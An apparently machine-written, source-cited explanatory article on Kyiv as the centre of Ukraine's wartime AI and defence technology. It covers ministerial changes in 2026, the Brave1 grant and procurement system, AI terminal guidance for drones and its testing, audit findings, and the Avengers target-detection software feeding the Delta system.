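# Kyiv as the hub of Ukraine's wartime AI and defence technology

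## The ministries, centres and universities behind Kyiv's wartime AI

Kyiv, Ukraine's capital, is home to the offices that fund, buy and regulate the country's artificial intelligence (AI) for the war with Russia and for public services. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, those offices have worked with private developers on drones that steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen, software that detects enemy equipment in video, and assistants that answer citizens' questions about government services. Two ministries do most of this work. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) runs digital public services and makes AI policy. The Ministry of Defence buys equipment for the armed forces and has had its own AI centre, called A1, since 2026. Brave1, a state-run cluster that gives defence-technology developers grants, testing and contacts with the military, links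 the two ministries, as Denisova explains in *Ukraine appoints Oleksandr Borniakov as interim digital transformation minister*.

Kyiv is most clearly a hub for government decisions. The president, parliament, both ministries and their AI centres are there. But Lviv, in the west of the country, hosts two of the industry's main gatherings: IT Arena, a technology conference, and Defense Tech Valley, where defence start-ups meet investors. Mykhailo Fedorov, who has led both ministries in turn, launched a robotics project at IT Arena in September 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Михайло Федоров запустив проєкт «Армія роботів», оголосивши про новий етап роботизації війни* (2026). Some of the funding comes from London and Washington, and developers train their software on combat footage from the front.

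### From public services to drones

Fedorov ran the digital side of Volodymyr Zelenskyy's 2019 presidential campaign, then took over the Ministry of Digital Transformation, created that year. Rzheutska (2026), in *Ukraine's new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform*, counts Diia and Diia.City among the successes of his time there. Diia is the state's app and portal for documents and public services. Diia.City is a special legal and tax regime for IT businesses, and Fedorov's deputy Oleksandr Borniakov was responsible for developing it. The digital ministry therefore already had working relations with the country's software companies before the invasion, although the Ministry of Defence was responsible for buying weapons. Those relations arguably mattered more for what followed than the app did.

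The invasion blurred that line within days. On 26 February 2022 Fedorov publicly asked Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite internet service, to send terminals to Ukraine, and the first ones arrived two days later. Starlink came to carry much of the army's communications, including drone video. That summer the ministry, the General Staff and the state fundraising platform UNITED24 began the Army of Drones, a programme to raise money for drones, buy them and train their pilots.

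Ground robots and gun turrets came next. Fedorov announced on Telegram that 25 Shablia combat turrets and five Rys ground platforms had gone to ten units along the front, Ukrinform reported in *Ukrainian operators train on robotic platforms supplied by Army of Drones project*. At about three machines per unit, the delivery is little evidence of scale, but it shows that the minister responsible for digital services was now equipping combat units. In November 2023 he also promised an "Army of Robots" and an "Army of Electronic Warfare", without giving details, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Minister* (2023). Nearly three years later, he reused the name "Army of Robots" for a private venture.

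### The changes of office in 2026

On 14 January 2026 parliament approved Fedorov as Minister of Defence, at the second attempt. At 34, he was the youngest person to hold the post. Zelenskyy justified the choice by arguing that Russia could exert pressure through the scale of its strikes and assaults, and that Ukraine had to answer with technology, faster weapons development and new tactics.

| Period | Minister of Digital Transformation | Minister of Defence |
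|---|---|---|
| To 14 January 2026 | Mykhailo Fedorov (from 2019) | Denys Shmyhal, the last of several |
| January to July 2026 | Oleksandr Borniakov, acting (from 15 January) | Mykhailo Fedorov (from 14 January) |
| From July 2026 | Oksana Ferchuk (from 16 July) | Yevhen Khmara, acting in July, appointed on 19 August |

The experts whom Rzheutska interviewed disagreed over whether a digital manager could solve the Ministry of Defence's problems. Ihor Reiterovych, a political scientist, thought that Fedorov could move quickly because he belonged to none of the ministry's internal groups of influence. Oleksandr Hara of the Center for Defense Strategies, a Ukrainian think tank, thought Fedorov was more useful in his existing post. He argued that many of the arms makers' difficulties lay outside the defence ministry's remit, since companies needed exports to earn profits to invest in development.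 He also argued that digitalisation would not end bribery without a reformed procurement system and civilian control.

In *Mykhailo Fedorov highlights 22 key achievements of the Ministry of Defence*, Fedorov's own account of his six months, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credits him with opening arms exports under a programme called Drone Deal and introducing competitive tenders for artillery rounds and hundreds of thousands of drones. The ministry also says that it bought more drones in four months than in the whole previous year, and that Ukraine's interception rate rose from 83% to 91% for attacking drones and from 47% to 87% for cruise missiles.

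These are a departing minister's figures for his own term. They don't include the number of attacks or the dates compared, and a change in what Russia fired could affect an interception rate as much as a change in the defence. Only the last of the 22 items mentions AI by name. It records the launch of A1, but the list gives no results for the centre.

The list opens with Starlink. Fedorov says the ministry got Russian forces' access to the network blocked. Michigan Public's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, likewise credits him with persuading Musk to switch off terminals that the Russian military was using. Neither ministry owned the network that Ukrainian units relied on, so in 2026, as in 2022, the minister had to win over its owner.

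### Why Fedorov lost the post

Parliament dismissed the entire government on 14 July 2026, and Zelenskyy did not renominate Fedorov. Two days later protesters in Kyiv and other cities demanded Fedorov's return and the resignation of the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi. Pavlo Yelizarov, a deputy commander of the air force whom Fedorov had brought in, resigned over the decision and called it a great blow to the country's defence capability.

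Fedorov blamed Syrskyi, telling reporters that the general had blocked attempts to modernise the army and had divided the country when his task was to find asymmetric ways of defeating Russia. "We can't keep going on what worked back then," Fedorov said. Zelenskyy gave a different reason, saying that the minister and the commander could not work together unless he mediated. He said he had wanted unity but the two sides had not found it, and he accepted part of the responsibility. Syrskyi answered the accusation with a call for unity, while Zelenskyy defended the reshuffle, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Syrsky Breaks Silence After Fedorov’s Attack* (2026).

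Everyone involved thus acknowledged the quarrel, but their statements don't settle whether Syrskyi obstructed useful reforms or resisted bad ones, since each comes from a party to the dispute. Zelenskyy did not criticise Fedorov's results in the remarks that Michigan Public reports, and he did not side with Syrskyi for long. NV's *Defense ministry operations remain steady as Fedorov’s team stays on* (2026) reports that he soon replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi and offered Fedorov other roles, including deputy prime minister for military innovation. Fedorov publicly refused, saying he would accept no position other than defence minister.

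The quarrel also showed a limit to the ministry's power. A defence minister can buy drones, fund AI projects and reward units that use them well, but the commander-in-chief runs the army that has to change how it works.

Zelenskyy was expected to nominate Ihor Klymenko, the interior minister and a former police general, for the vacancy. Parliament instead appointed Khmara with 312 votes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Who Is Yevhen Khmara, Ukraine’s New Defense Minister*. Khmara came to the ministry from special operations, unlike Fedorov, who came from software. He joined the Alpha special operations centre of Ukraine's Security Service in 2011, became its commander in 2023, and has had a role in the long-range strikes on Russian oil refineries and depots.

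Ferchuk moved from the defence ministry to the digital ministry, the reverse of Fedorov's move. Before becoming an adviser to the defence minister in 2022, she held senior posts in telecommunications and at the delivery company Nova Poshta, and developed an electronic document system. She became deputy defence minister for digital development in July 2025, and a year later parliament appointed her to head the digital ministry, according to Censor.NET's *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry*. Borniakov now chairs Brave1's supervisory board. The two ministries formally have separate tasks, but the same small group of people has run the digital side of both.

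Whether the work survived the change of minister is harder to judge. Tetiana Nikolaenko, deputy head of the defence ministry's Public Anti-corruption Council, had complained in January about the constant turnover at the top of the ministry. In September she told Radio NV that this time "only the minister himself left". Most of Fedorov's team had stayed, including the procurement officials Mstyslav Banik and Artem Romaniukov. Her earlier criticism makes her account more credible than a ministry press release. But her account covers procurement, and she offered no comparable evidence about A1 or how readily the army adopts new technology, the issue Fedorov and Syrskyi had fought over.

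### Fedorov outside government

On 28 August, within days of Khmara's appointment, Fedorov announced that he would advise Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, on defence innovation while continuing with projects in Ukraine, as Sukhov reported in *Ukrainian ex-Defense Minister Fedorov becomes adviser to Italian official* (2026). He then went to the United States to raise money for an investment fund. The fund is meant to back Ukrainian start-ups and create its own companies, in battlefield robotics, interceptor drones and cheap missiles that use AI, according to Tech.eu's *Former Ukraine defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov plans new defence tech investment fund* (2026).

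On 1 September Fedorov named the first key investor, Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir. Fedorov presented the venture as a fund for Ukraine's defence industry, while Karp, quoted in *Fedorov secures Palantir CEO investment for his new fund* (NV, 2026), spoke of a company that would turn Ukrainian knowledge of modern warfare into "a product for allied countries". These aims are compatible, but they would not always lead to the same investments. A week later Fedorov promised that the fund would be the largest of its kind in Ukraine, based in Kyiv and accompanied by a think tank on war. It still had no name, size or starting date, as Mukhina noted in *We found the key to the Russians* (2026).

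Karp also said he had worked with Fedorov for five years, and Fedorov was a minister for nearly all of that time, so the terms of the fund are a matter of public interest. Первак pointed out in *Федоров заявив про намір в США залучити інвестиції для фонду оборонних технологій*, a report for Radio Svoboda, that when Fedorov announced his plans he did not disclose whether he would profit from the fund or what part he would play in managing it. This does not show wrongdoing, but a former minister who knows what the armed forces plan to buy, and whose former staff still run procurement, has an advantage over other investors, and only disclosure would let outsiders see how he uses it.

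The "Army of Robots" followed in late September. Fedorov modelled it on the Army of Drones but placed it in the private sector, and he invited defence companies and engineers to apply, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Экс-министр обороны Федоров объявил о запуске «Армии роботов» и ищет инженеров* (2026). One stated aim, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*, is for a humanoid robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months, which puts the deadline in spring 2027. Unlike the earlier programme, which had a ministry behind it with access to the General Staff and public donations, the new one has to find its own money and persuade the army to take its machines.

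By December 2026 Fedorov was also in dispute with parliament. A temporary investigative commission had voted to have the National Police bring him to a hearing on 7 December. The vote made no finding about his conduct. In a letter of 4 December his lawyer, Kateryna Maslova, replied that he had received no official summons, that the law requires at least three days' written notice, and that he had given valid reasons for missing earlier sessions. She called a decision to compel him unlawful and said he had trips and meetings planned until 21 December. The commission's chairman, Oleksii Honcharenko, published the letter, which the news site Главком covered in *Федоров уперше відповів на вимогу примусово прибути на засідання ТСК* (2026).

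Even so, public distrust of Fedorov tripled in three months, according to a survey by the polling group Rating cited by the political scientist Yevhen Mahda, who attributed the rise to what Fedorov had done and said since his dismissal (Бойко, *Недовіра до ексміністра оборони Федорова за три місяці збільшилася в 3 рази*, 2026). That explanation is Mahda's interpretation rather than a poll result, and distrust may still be modest if it started low.

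### The WINWIN AI Center of Excellence

The digital ministry's main instrument for AI is the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, launched in early 2025 and named after WINWIN, the national innovation strategy to 2030. Britain's Foreign Office and the consultancy Deloitte UK helped develop the centre. It works as an incubator, in which a team collects requests from government bodies, builds or commissions tools together with businesses, tests them and puts them into service. It was to focus first on the public sector and defence, according to Digital State UA's *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence launched in Ukraine*.

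*WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, lists six goals for the centre. The first is to transform public administration through AI products, and the second is to integrate AI into defence to secure victory "on the battlefield and in cyberspace". The others are to build a national language model and the computing infrastructure for it, to foster a professional community and wider use of AI in society, to encourage AI in science, and to make Ukrainian businesses more competitive.

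The ten products that the centre had made public by April 2026 almost entirely served the first of these goals, and none was a defence product. Four were finished: the AI assistant on the Diia portal, two chatbots named Nadiia and Natalka, and an assistant that automates record-keeping in state registries. Three were in pilot use, including a tool for drafting legislation. The ministry says this tool produces documents in 96 hours instead of weeks, but gives no measure of how good the drafts are. The other three were in development, including one that analyses documents for Ukraine's integration into the European Union.

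Secrecy could explain the gap, since a ministry at war has good reason not to advertise military software. The work may also have moved, because a second centre for military AI under Fedorov's old ministry had less to do once he had gone to the Ministry of Defence and launched A1 there. The product list is not enough to tell which explanation is right. On the public record, the centre has a defence mandate, but its products are office and customer-service tools. An official who credits it with battlefield results would need other evidence.

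The centre's leadership has also changed. Danylo Tsvok was its first head, and Roman Kyslyi now holds the title of Chief AI Officer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's overview of AI policy. The overview names Ferchuk as minister, so it dates from July 2026 or later.

In the same overview, the ministry states its largest ambition, which is for Ukraine to be among the top three countries in putting AI to use by 2030. It names no index or starting position. The choice of index would matter because a ranking of how well governments are prepared for AI measures something different from how widely hospitals, companies or army units use it. Other targets have the same weakness. The ministry wants AI start-ups to grow by at least 50% a year, but does not specify whether this refers to their number or their revenue. It also wants Ukraine to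 have "the world's best legal framework" for developing AI, and more AI developers and specialists than any other country in Europe.

A national AI strategy could include the missing definitions, a budget and the names of those responsible. The ministry still lists that strategy and an investment programme for AI research as things it intends to develop. The 2030 target therefore came before the plan for reaching it, and about four years remain.

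### The universities

The centre's fifth goal, AI in science, depends on people outside the ministries, and none of the ten products is a research tool. In Kyiv the obvious candidates are Igor Sikorsky Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, home of the Institute for Applied System Analysis, and Taras Shevchenko National University, with its Faculty of Computer Science and Cybernetics. The ministry counts academia among the centre's stakeholders and invites educational institutions to join its AI community, but it names neither university as a partner. It lists as partners itself, the WINWIN strategy, Britain's development aid programme and the Eurasia Foundation, which runs a British-funded digitalisation project in Ukraine.

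This neither establishes nor rules out a link between either university and the state's military AI. A laboratory may work for an army unit, a drone maker or the Ministry of Defence without the digital ministry having any reason to mention it. Evidence of such work would have to come from the universities' own papers, grants and contracts.

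## How Brave1 brings AI drones from start-ups to the front

Most of the AI aboard Ukrainian attack drones only guides them through the last stretch of an attack. A pilot steers an FPV drone using the view from its camera until a target appears, then selects the target on the screen. Software tracks the target in the video and steers the drone into it. Developers call this automatic, terminal or last-mile guidance. They often sell it as a separate module, a small computer loaded with the software, which fits drones from different makers, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

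Radio jamming made this software valuable. An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands over a radio link, which a jammer near the target can break in the last seconds of the flight. If the software is already tracking the target, the drone can complete the attack without the link. The alternative is to trail a fibre-optic cable, which replaces the radio link and so can't be jammed. KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, calls the rapid spread of fibre-optic FPV drones a defining market trend of 2025.

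The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from the CSIS study, in which strike success rises from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, each hit takes an average of about 1.3–1.4 drones instead of 5–10. CSIS itself reports one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

CSIS based its figures on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom had products to sell, and ran no trials. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be at least sevenfold. A success could also mean that a drone landed within a "reasonable radius" rather than hitting a chosen point on the target. The technology was still rare. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5%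 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built that year. The estimate is best read as what early users and makers believed before the ministry had compared the products under common conditions.

### From registration to grant

A start-up with a guidance module begins by registering it with Brave1, which pays nothing at this stage. Brave1's operations chief, Iryna Zabolotna, told the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал that more than 2,500 companies with over 5,000 products had joined by August 2026. The product total includes both early ideas and finished weapons, so it is a better measure of interest in the cluster than of output.

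In the defence review that follows, experts give the product an overall score and a separate readiness score, which limit how large a grant the developer can request. Under the 2024 rules of the state fund that pays the grants, the Innovation Development Fund's *Положення про Грантову програму Brave1*, a product with 4 points on each could receive up to UAH 500,000 and one with 5 on each up to UAH 2 million. Brave1 later raised the ceiling to UAH 8 million (about $200,000 at the fund's 2024 rate of 40 hryvnias to the dollar). It set higher thresholds for the larger grants, including an overall score of at least 7 and a readiness score of at least 6, according to Militarnyi's *Brave1 Increases Defense Tech Grants to UAH 8 Million for Ukrainian Developers*.

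Under the 2024 rules, a grant application went through four steps. Fund staff checked the papers, usually in two working days. Three anonymous experts then took about three days each to judge how much the money would advance the product and whether its goals were realistic. If their average score was below 6 out of 10, the application was rejected. Otherwise, the fund's supervisory board decided by majority vote, and the winner had 20 working days to supply documents for the contract. The grant covered one to six months of work. Developers did not have to repay it unless they had given false information or broken the rules, or the board demanded it back.

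In practice the process took much longer than those steps suggest. According to dev.ua's *Brave1 launches new grants worth UAH 2.7 billion for defense technologies*, Brave1 revised the process in 2025 and halved the time for considering an application to a month and a half, so it must have taken about three months before. The board now looks at each application twice, before and after the document check. Some of the delay comes at the end of the process. For 2024 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine counted 337 applications against a planned 560. Of these, 286 had led to contracts, 49 were still in paperwork and developers had withdrawn from two.

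By September 2026 Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion, according to Ministry of Defence figures in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*. The averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Programme | Grants | Total (UAH) | Average (UAH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 977 | 2.3 billion | 2.4 million |
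| Special programme for missiles and AI | 20 | 145 million | 7.3 million |
| Competitions for products with set specifications | 34 | 3.7 billion | 109 million |
| EU4UA Defence Tech, with international partners | 11 | 81 million | 7.4 million |

Thirty-four projects thus received about 60% of the money. Many of them concern missiles, air defence and explosives, and the totals don't separate AI from the rest. The clearest sign that AI is a priority is a competition the two ministries opened in September 2025, offering a manufacturer up to UAH 100 million. *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2025) lists the wanted products, including autonomous drones and guidance modules for interceptor drones, which bring down other drones.

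Foreign partners add money and test sites. BraveTech EU, a joint programme of Brave1, the European Commission and the European Defence Agency, selects companies through contests and then tests the winners' products in field campaigns. The European Defence Agency (2026) has €35 million for the field campaigns until the end of 2028. Brave1 has also signed agreements with the aircraft maker Airbus and the Swedish arms company Saab. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab* presents these agreements as the start of a scheme to bring large contractors into Ukraine's defence industry, but mentions no orders or sums.

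### The guidance test of September 2026

Developers usually test their own products, and Brave1 helps them find a test range. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence and Brave1 ran a test that was more useful to buyers, giving seven companies' guidance systems the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 km, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase, according to its *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

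A pass says little about how reliable any one system is. Suppose that each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least two hits in three attempts is then 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which gives these results:

| True hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 78% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 97% |

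A system that misses half the time therefore has a 50% chance of being recommended, and one that hits 70% of the time fails the test more than one time in five. As a result, the army could buy a mediocre product and reject a good one.

The result for the whole group is more informative. If all seven systems had hit only half the time, six or more would have passed in about 6% of such tests, compared with just over half of tests if the true rate were 70%. So the typical system probably hit more than half the time on the range, and the CSIS figure of 70–80% is at least compatible with the outcome. But the ministry's description of the range test mentions no jamming, smoke, decoys or bad weather, and CSIS lists weather and fast or camouflaged targets among the problems that had slowed the use of AI at the front.

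The ministry also stated that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave neither the starting number nor the number of attempts. The increase could come entirely from using ten times as many guided drones, with no improvement in the software. The ministry's figure for the number of products in use is perhaps more informative: units already use over 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. With many units buying so many products, there is good reason to hold comparative tests, with more than three attempts per team.

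### Codification

State agencies cannot buy a weapon for the army until the Ministry of Defence has codified it by entering it in the supply system under a NATO stock number, as Mezha's *Brave1 launches codification site for military technology* explains. The manufacturer submits five documents: a description of the product's performance, a test programme, a test report, draft technical specifications and a statement that the design documents exist. A military representative checks the design documents, and a commission compares the test results with the performance the manufacturer declared. The Ministry of Defence's *Codification of military equipment samples* lists these steps but gives no fee or deadline for any of them.

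An application can fail because the paperwork is incomplete or because the product falls short of its own description. Codification therefore confirms that a drone does roughly what its maker promised, so a weak product can pass if its maker promised little. While he was digital minister, Fedorov said 200 Brave1 products had been codified, more than 110 of them drones. That is a small share of the thousands of registered products, though the two counts come from different dates and many registered products were never close to production.

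This procedure is poorly suited to guidance software, which developers have to retrain as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A maker who improves the performance of a codified product has to run new tests and get the changed specifications approved. It is unclear from the ministry's guide whether a retrained model counts as such an improvement. If it does, makers have a reason to delay updates or leave them unrecorded. In one helpful step, according to CSIS, the authorities have begun to codify guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them.

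### How units buy and rate their drones

The traditional buyer is the Defence Procurement Agency, a state enterprise under the Ministry of Defence. The General Staff names a drone and its manufacturer, and the agency signs the contract. Since 2025, units have also been able to choose their own equipment through two linked online systems. Brave1 Market is a catalogue where soldiers compare products and contact manufacturers, and DOT-Chain Defence is the procurement agency's ordering system. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Launches World’s First Combat Tech Marketplace*, Brave1 Market opened with over 1,000 products, including some without codification, so that soldiers could get useful equipment before the paperwork was complete.

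Units pay with budget money or with ePoints, a closed currency they earn in combat. Petrov gives examples of the rates in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*: 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. A unit can also earn points by sending a robot on a supply run instead of soldiers. Units collected 914,101 points in one month. The Security Service's Alpha centre, which Khmara commanded before he became defence minister, came first with 101,074 points, or 11% of the total. Brave1 gave no examples of drone prices in points, so outsiders can't work out how much equipment a high score buys.

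The scheme rewards units for results and lets them spend what they earn on equipment that worked, which is a sensible way to find out which drones soldiers value. The risk is that well-equipped units score well and can buy more good equipment, while units on quiet or badly supplied parts of the front have fewer chances to earn.

Soldiers and volunteers have also objected that competition for points discourages units from sharing information with their neighbours. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, replied in a January 2026 interview with dev.ua, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, that his team had not seen this and that any cases were perhaps isolated. He added that Brave1 had repeatedly changed the tariff after complaints, for example to reward minelaying and supply missions by ground robots. His only examples of information sharing were of brigades exchanging technical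 ideas, which do not show whether rival units tell each other where targets are.

Delivery times have fallen from several months to several weeks in the better cases, according to Hrytseniuk. By July 2026, units had bought drones worth over UAH 35 billion through Brave1 Market in a year, according to РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*. Some manufacturers that had sold mainly to volunteers and run their factories at 10–20% of capacity have since received state orders.

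Since October 2025 soldiers have also been able to rate drones in DOT-Chain Defence and comment on their build quality, ease of use and resistance to jamming. At first only the military could see the ratings, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2025) promised to open them to manufacturers later. For a guidance module, these reviews may be more useful than a range test because they come from people who have used it under jamming. They are also less controlled, since a unit's rating reflects its pilots, sector and luck as well as the product.

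### The Fourth Law and Swarmer

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who had co-founded the pet-camera company Petcube, started The Fourth Law in 2023. The company makes guidance modules for FPV drones and, like its competitors, advertises higher hit rates. The September test could have provided an independent check on such claims, but the ministry did not name the six companies that passed or the one that failed.

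Swarmer, which Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded in the same year, writes software that lets one operator direct several drones. The operator assigns a target area, and the drones divide the work among themselves and time their approach. In September 2025 the company announced it had raised $15 million, mostly from American investors. The best outside evidence that the software is used in combat is a Wall Street Journal report from that month, in which a Ukrainian officer said their unit had used it more than 100 times. The unit usually flew three drones together, one to observe and two to drop small bombs.

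Calling three drones a swarm is an exaggeration. CSIS uses the term only for groups of drones that communicate, decide and adapt together, and it found only small experiments with these in Ukraine in 2025. For now, the practical benefit is that one crew can do what previously took several, which matters to an army short of soldiers. Swarming systems were among Brave1's priorities when it invited grant applications in 2026.

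KSE Institute, which consulted Brave1's experts for its report, estimates that Ukrainian defence-technology companies raised about $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments in AI and software. Investors favoured these because they see them as less risky than weapons production and less exposed to export limits. Investment reflects what investors expect and is weak evidence of how a product performs in combat.

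### What the auditors found

The most thorough outside judgement of the grants comes from Ukraine's state audit body, the Accounting Chamber, which published its conclusions on 2024 and the first half of 2025 in *Розвиток інновацій та технологій для потреб оборони під час воєнного стану* in December 2025. The Chamber credits the programme with getting some of the funded drones, ground robots and jamming systems through codification and into combat units.

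Its criticisms concern how to tell whether the money was well spent. The programme's output and quality results were only 25% to 85% of target, and some of those targets measured how much money the fund had spent rather than what it had achieved. The fund signed 329 contracts, worth UAH 507 million, before its rules formally defined the programme's goals and priorities. The supervisory board could disregard the experts' scores and refuse a project without giving reasons, which may be the most discouraging finding for start-ups.

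In the official news, ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* relayed Fedorov's account that the grants had "proven" their effectiveness, and mentioned the Chamber's recommendations only as a way to improve the cluster's work. The praise has a basis in the audit, but the account omits every shortcoming the auditors listed.

By May 2026 the fund and the digital ministry had carried out eight of the 11 recommendations, according to the Chamber's follow-up. The board must now record its reasons when it rejects a higher-scoring project in a grant competition. Grantees must create jobs and pay taxes in proportion to their grant or face a fine of 10% of it, and must give 30 days' notice before they agree to transfer technology abroad. The fund must also monitor products after their grants end. The two ministries had meanwhile agreed to move the fund from the digital ministry to the Ministry of Defence,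 which would put the grants and most of the purchasing under one minister.

The lack of such monitoring until 2026 weakens Brave1's own account of its failures. Hrytseniuk said in January that the cluster had issued over 800 grants and sued only 11 companies for refunds. He argued that this was a better record than that of venture capital funds, which expect most of their start-ups to fail. But that rate, about 1.4%, covers only lawsuits. Hrytseniuk acknowledged that other grantees had stopped work, could not expand production or lost out to better products, but he did not say how many. He said more than 100 grantees had become successful companies, and it is unclear what happened to the rest. Failure is acceptable in a programme meant to try risky ideas, however, and since 2025 banks have checked grantees' spending before the money goes out, which should prevent some of the disputes.

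Purchasing involves far more money and has drawn harsher findings. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine audited drone purchases made mainly in 2024 and found that more than half of state contracts with Ukrainian manufacturers broke procurement rules, according to its *Інформаційне повідомлення про виконання рішення Рахункової палати від 06.03.2026 № 8-1* (2026). It put the shortcomings at over UAH 77 billion, which is the value of the transactions in which auditors found faults, not an estimate of money stolen or lost. The detailed conclusions are secret. A wider audit of arms purchases in 2025 found that buyers spent almost UAH 580 billion of UAH 614 billion without competition, according to the Chamber's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026). Suppliers also held UAH 66 billion in overdue advances at the start of 2026, and by the middle of the year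 the state had cut overdue advances by UAH 62 billion.

Fedorov's remedy was to buy through tenders, in which the military describes what it needs and manufacturers compete to supply it. The change stalled in the summer he was dismissed. By mid-August the procurement agency had received only a small share of the technical specifications, and manufacturers' associations warned of a breakdown in supply. Miroshnychenko (2026), the editor of a Ukrainian defence publication, considers that warning exaggerated in the opinion article *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded*, because the ministry kept signing contracts under the old procedure. But part of the funding comes from a European loan with transparency conditions, so the tenders can't be delayed indefinitely.

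He also complains about the length of contracts. Makers of complex weapons need orders covering 12 to 18 months to produce efficiently. The ministry has announced long-term contracts, but he writes that they don't work in practice. Companies buy components with their own profits and hope that an order will follow, while the industry runs at barely half its capacity. A maker of guidance modules faces less risk than a missile maker because it can change its software between orders. But it still has to pay for chips and cameras in advance, and the ministry's recommendation after the September test was not yet an order.

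## How combat data are used to find targets, and who decides to strike

Ukrainian units film far more of the front than people can watch. By June 2026, the archive of drone footage held more than two million hours and was growing by over five terabytes a day, according to *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026). The Ministry of Defence uses AI software called Avengers to search video for enemy equipment. The results go to Delta, the military's shared digital map and command system.

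Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone enthusiasts formed in 2014, developed the early versions of Delta. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies later took over the work, and in February 2023 the government approved Delta for use across the armed forces. Units at every level now use it to follow the battle and plan operations, as Elena Davlikanova writes for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

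Delta receives drone video as well as data from Zvook, an acoustic reconnaissance system, and Griselda, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. CSIS found that the military increasingly required drone and sensor makers, including foreign ones, to connect their products to such shared systems. These connections let an artillery crew fire at a vehicle that another unit's drone has found, but a wrong mark on the shared map can also mislead many units at once.

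### What the detection counts measure

Avengers draws a box around anything in the video that resembles the tanks, guns, soldiers or drones in its training data. People then check the target and decide whether it is worth a drone or a shell. Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter for human judgement, not a replacement, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on human control in the war. The ministry's fullest account of the system is the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from August 2026. The published figures measure different things:

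| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 a week | Enemy assets that Avengers identifies | The Cipher Brief |
| Over 100,000 a month | Drone video streams that the software processes | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| 70% | Share of enemy targets that it detects in real time | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Over 2,000 a day | Russian assets that it helps units to target | CEPA, citing the ministry |
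| Over 6,600 a day | Targets hit, as recorded in Delta | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |

Only the last row counts hits, and it doesn't separate the targets that AI found from the rest. A vehicle that is hit may also be repairable. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the system has audited the ministry's counts of frames, streams and detections.

The 70% figure means that if 100 enemy vehicles are in view, the software finds 70 and misses 30. The ministry doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which an operator deciding whether to trust a box needs more than the detection rate. If the software also marked 30 harmless objects, 70% of its boxes would be right, but if it marked 700, only 9% would be. "All enemy targets" can also only mean those that somebody had already identified, so a tank that nobody spotted doesn't count as a miss.

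Any such figure also goes out of date. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka told CEPA that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers therefore favour small models trained on small, specific datasets. These models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. CSIS also reports that recognition range had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat.

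### Training on footage that stays in Ukraine

Private companies need combat footage to keep their models current, but the state doesn't want to hand over the raw archive. Its first solution was Brave1 Dataroom, which the two ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute launched with the American company Palantir in January 2026. The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software and began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed-type attack drones. Ukrainian developers must pass a security check to use it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 companies had access by June, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry also said that real-world data significantly improve accuracy, but gave no before-and-after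 figures.

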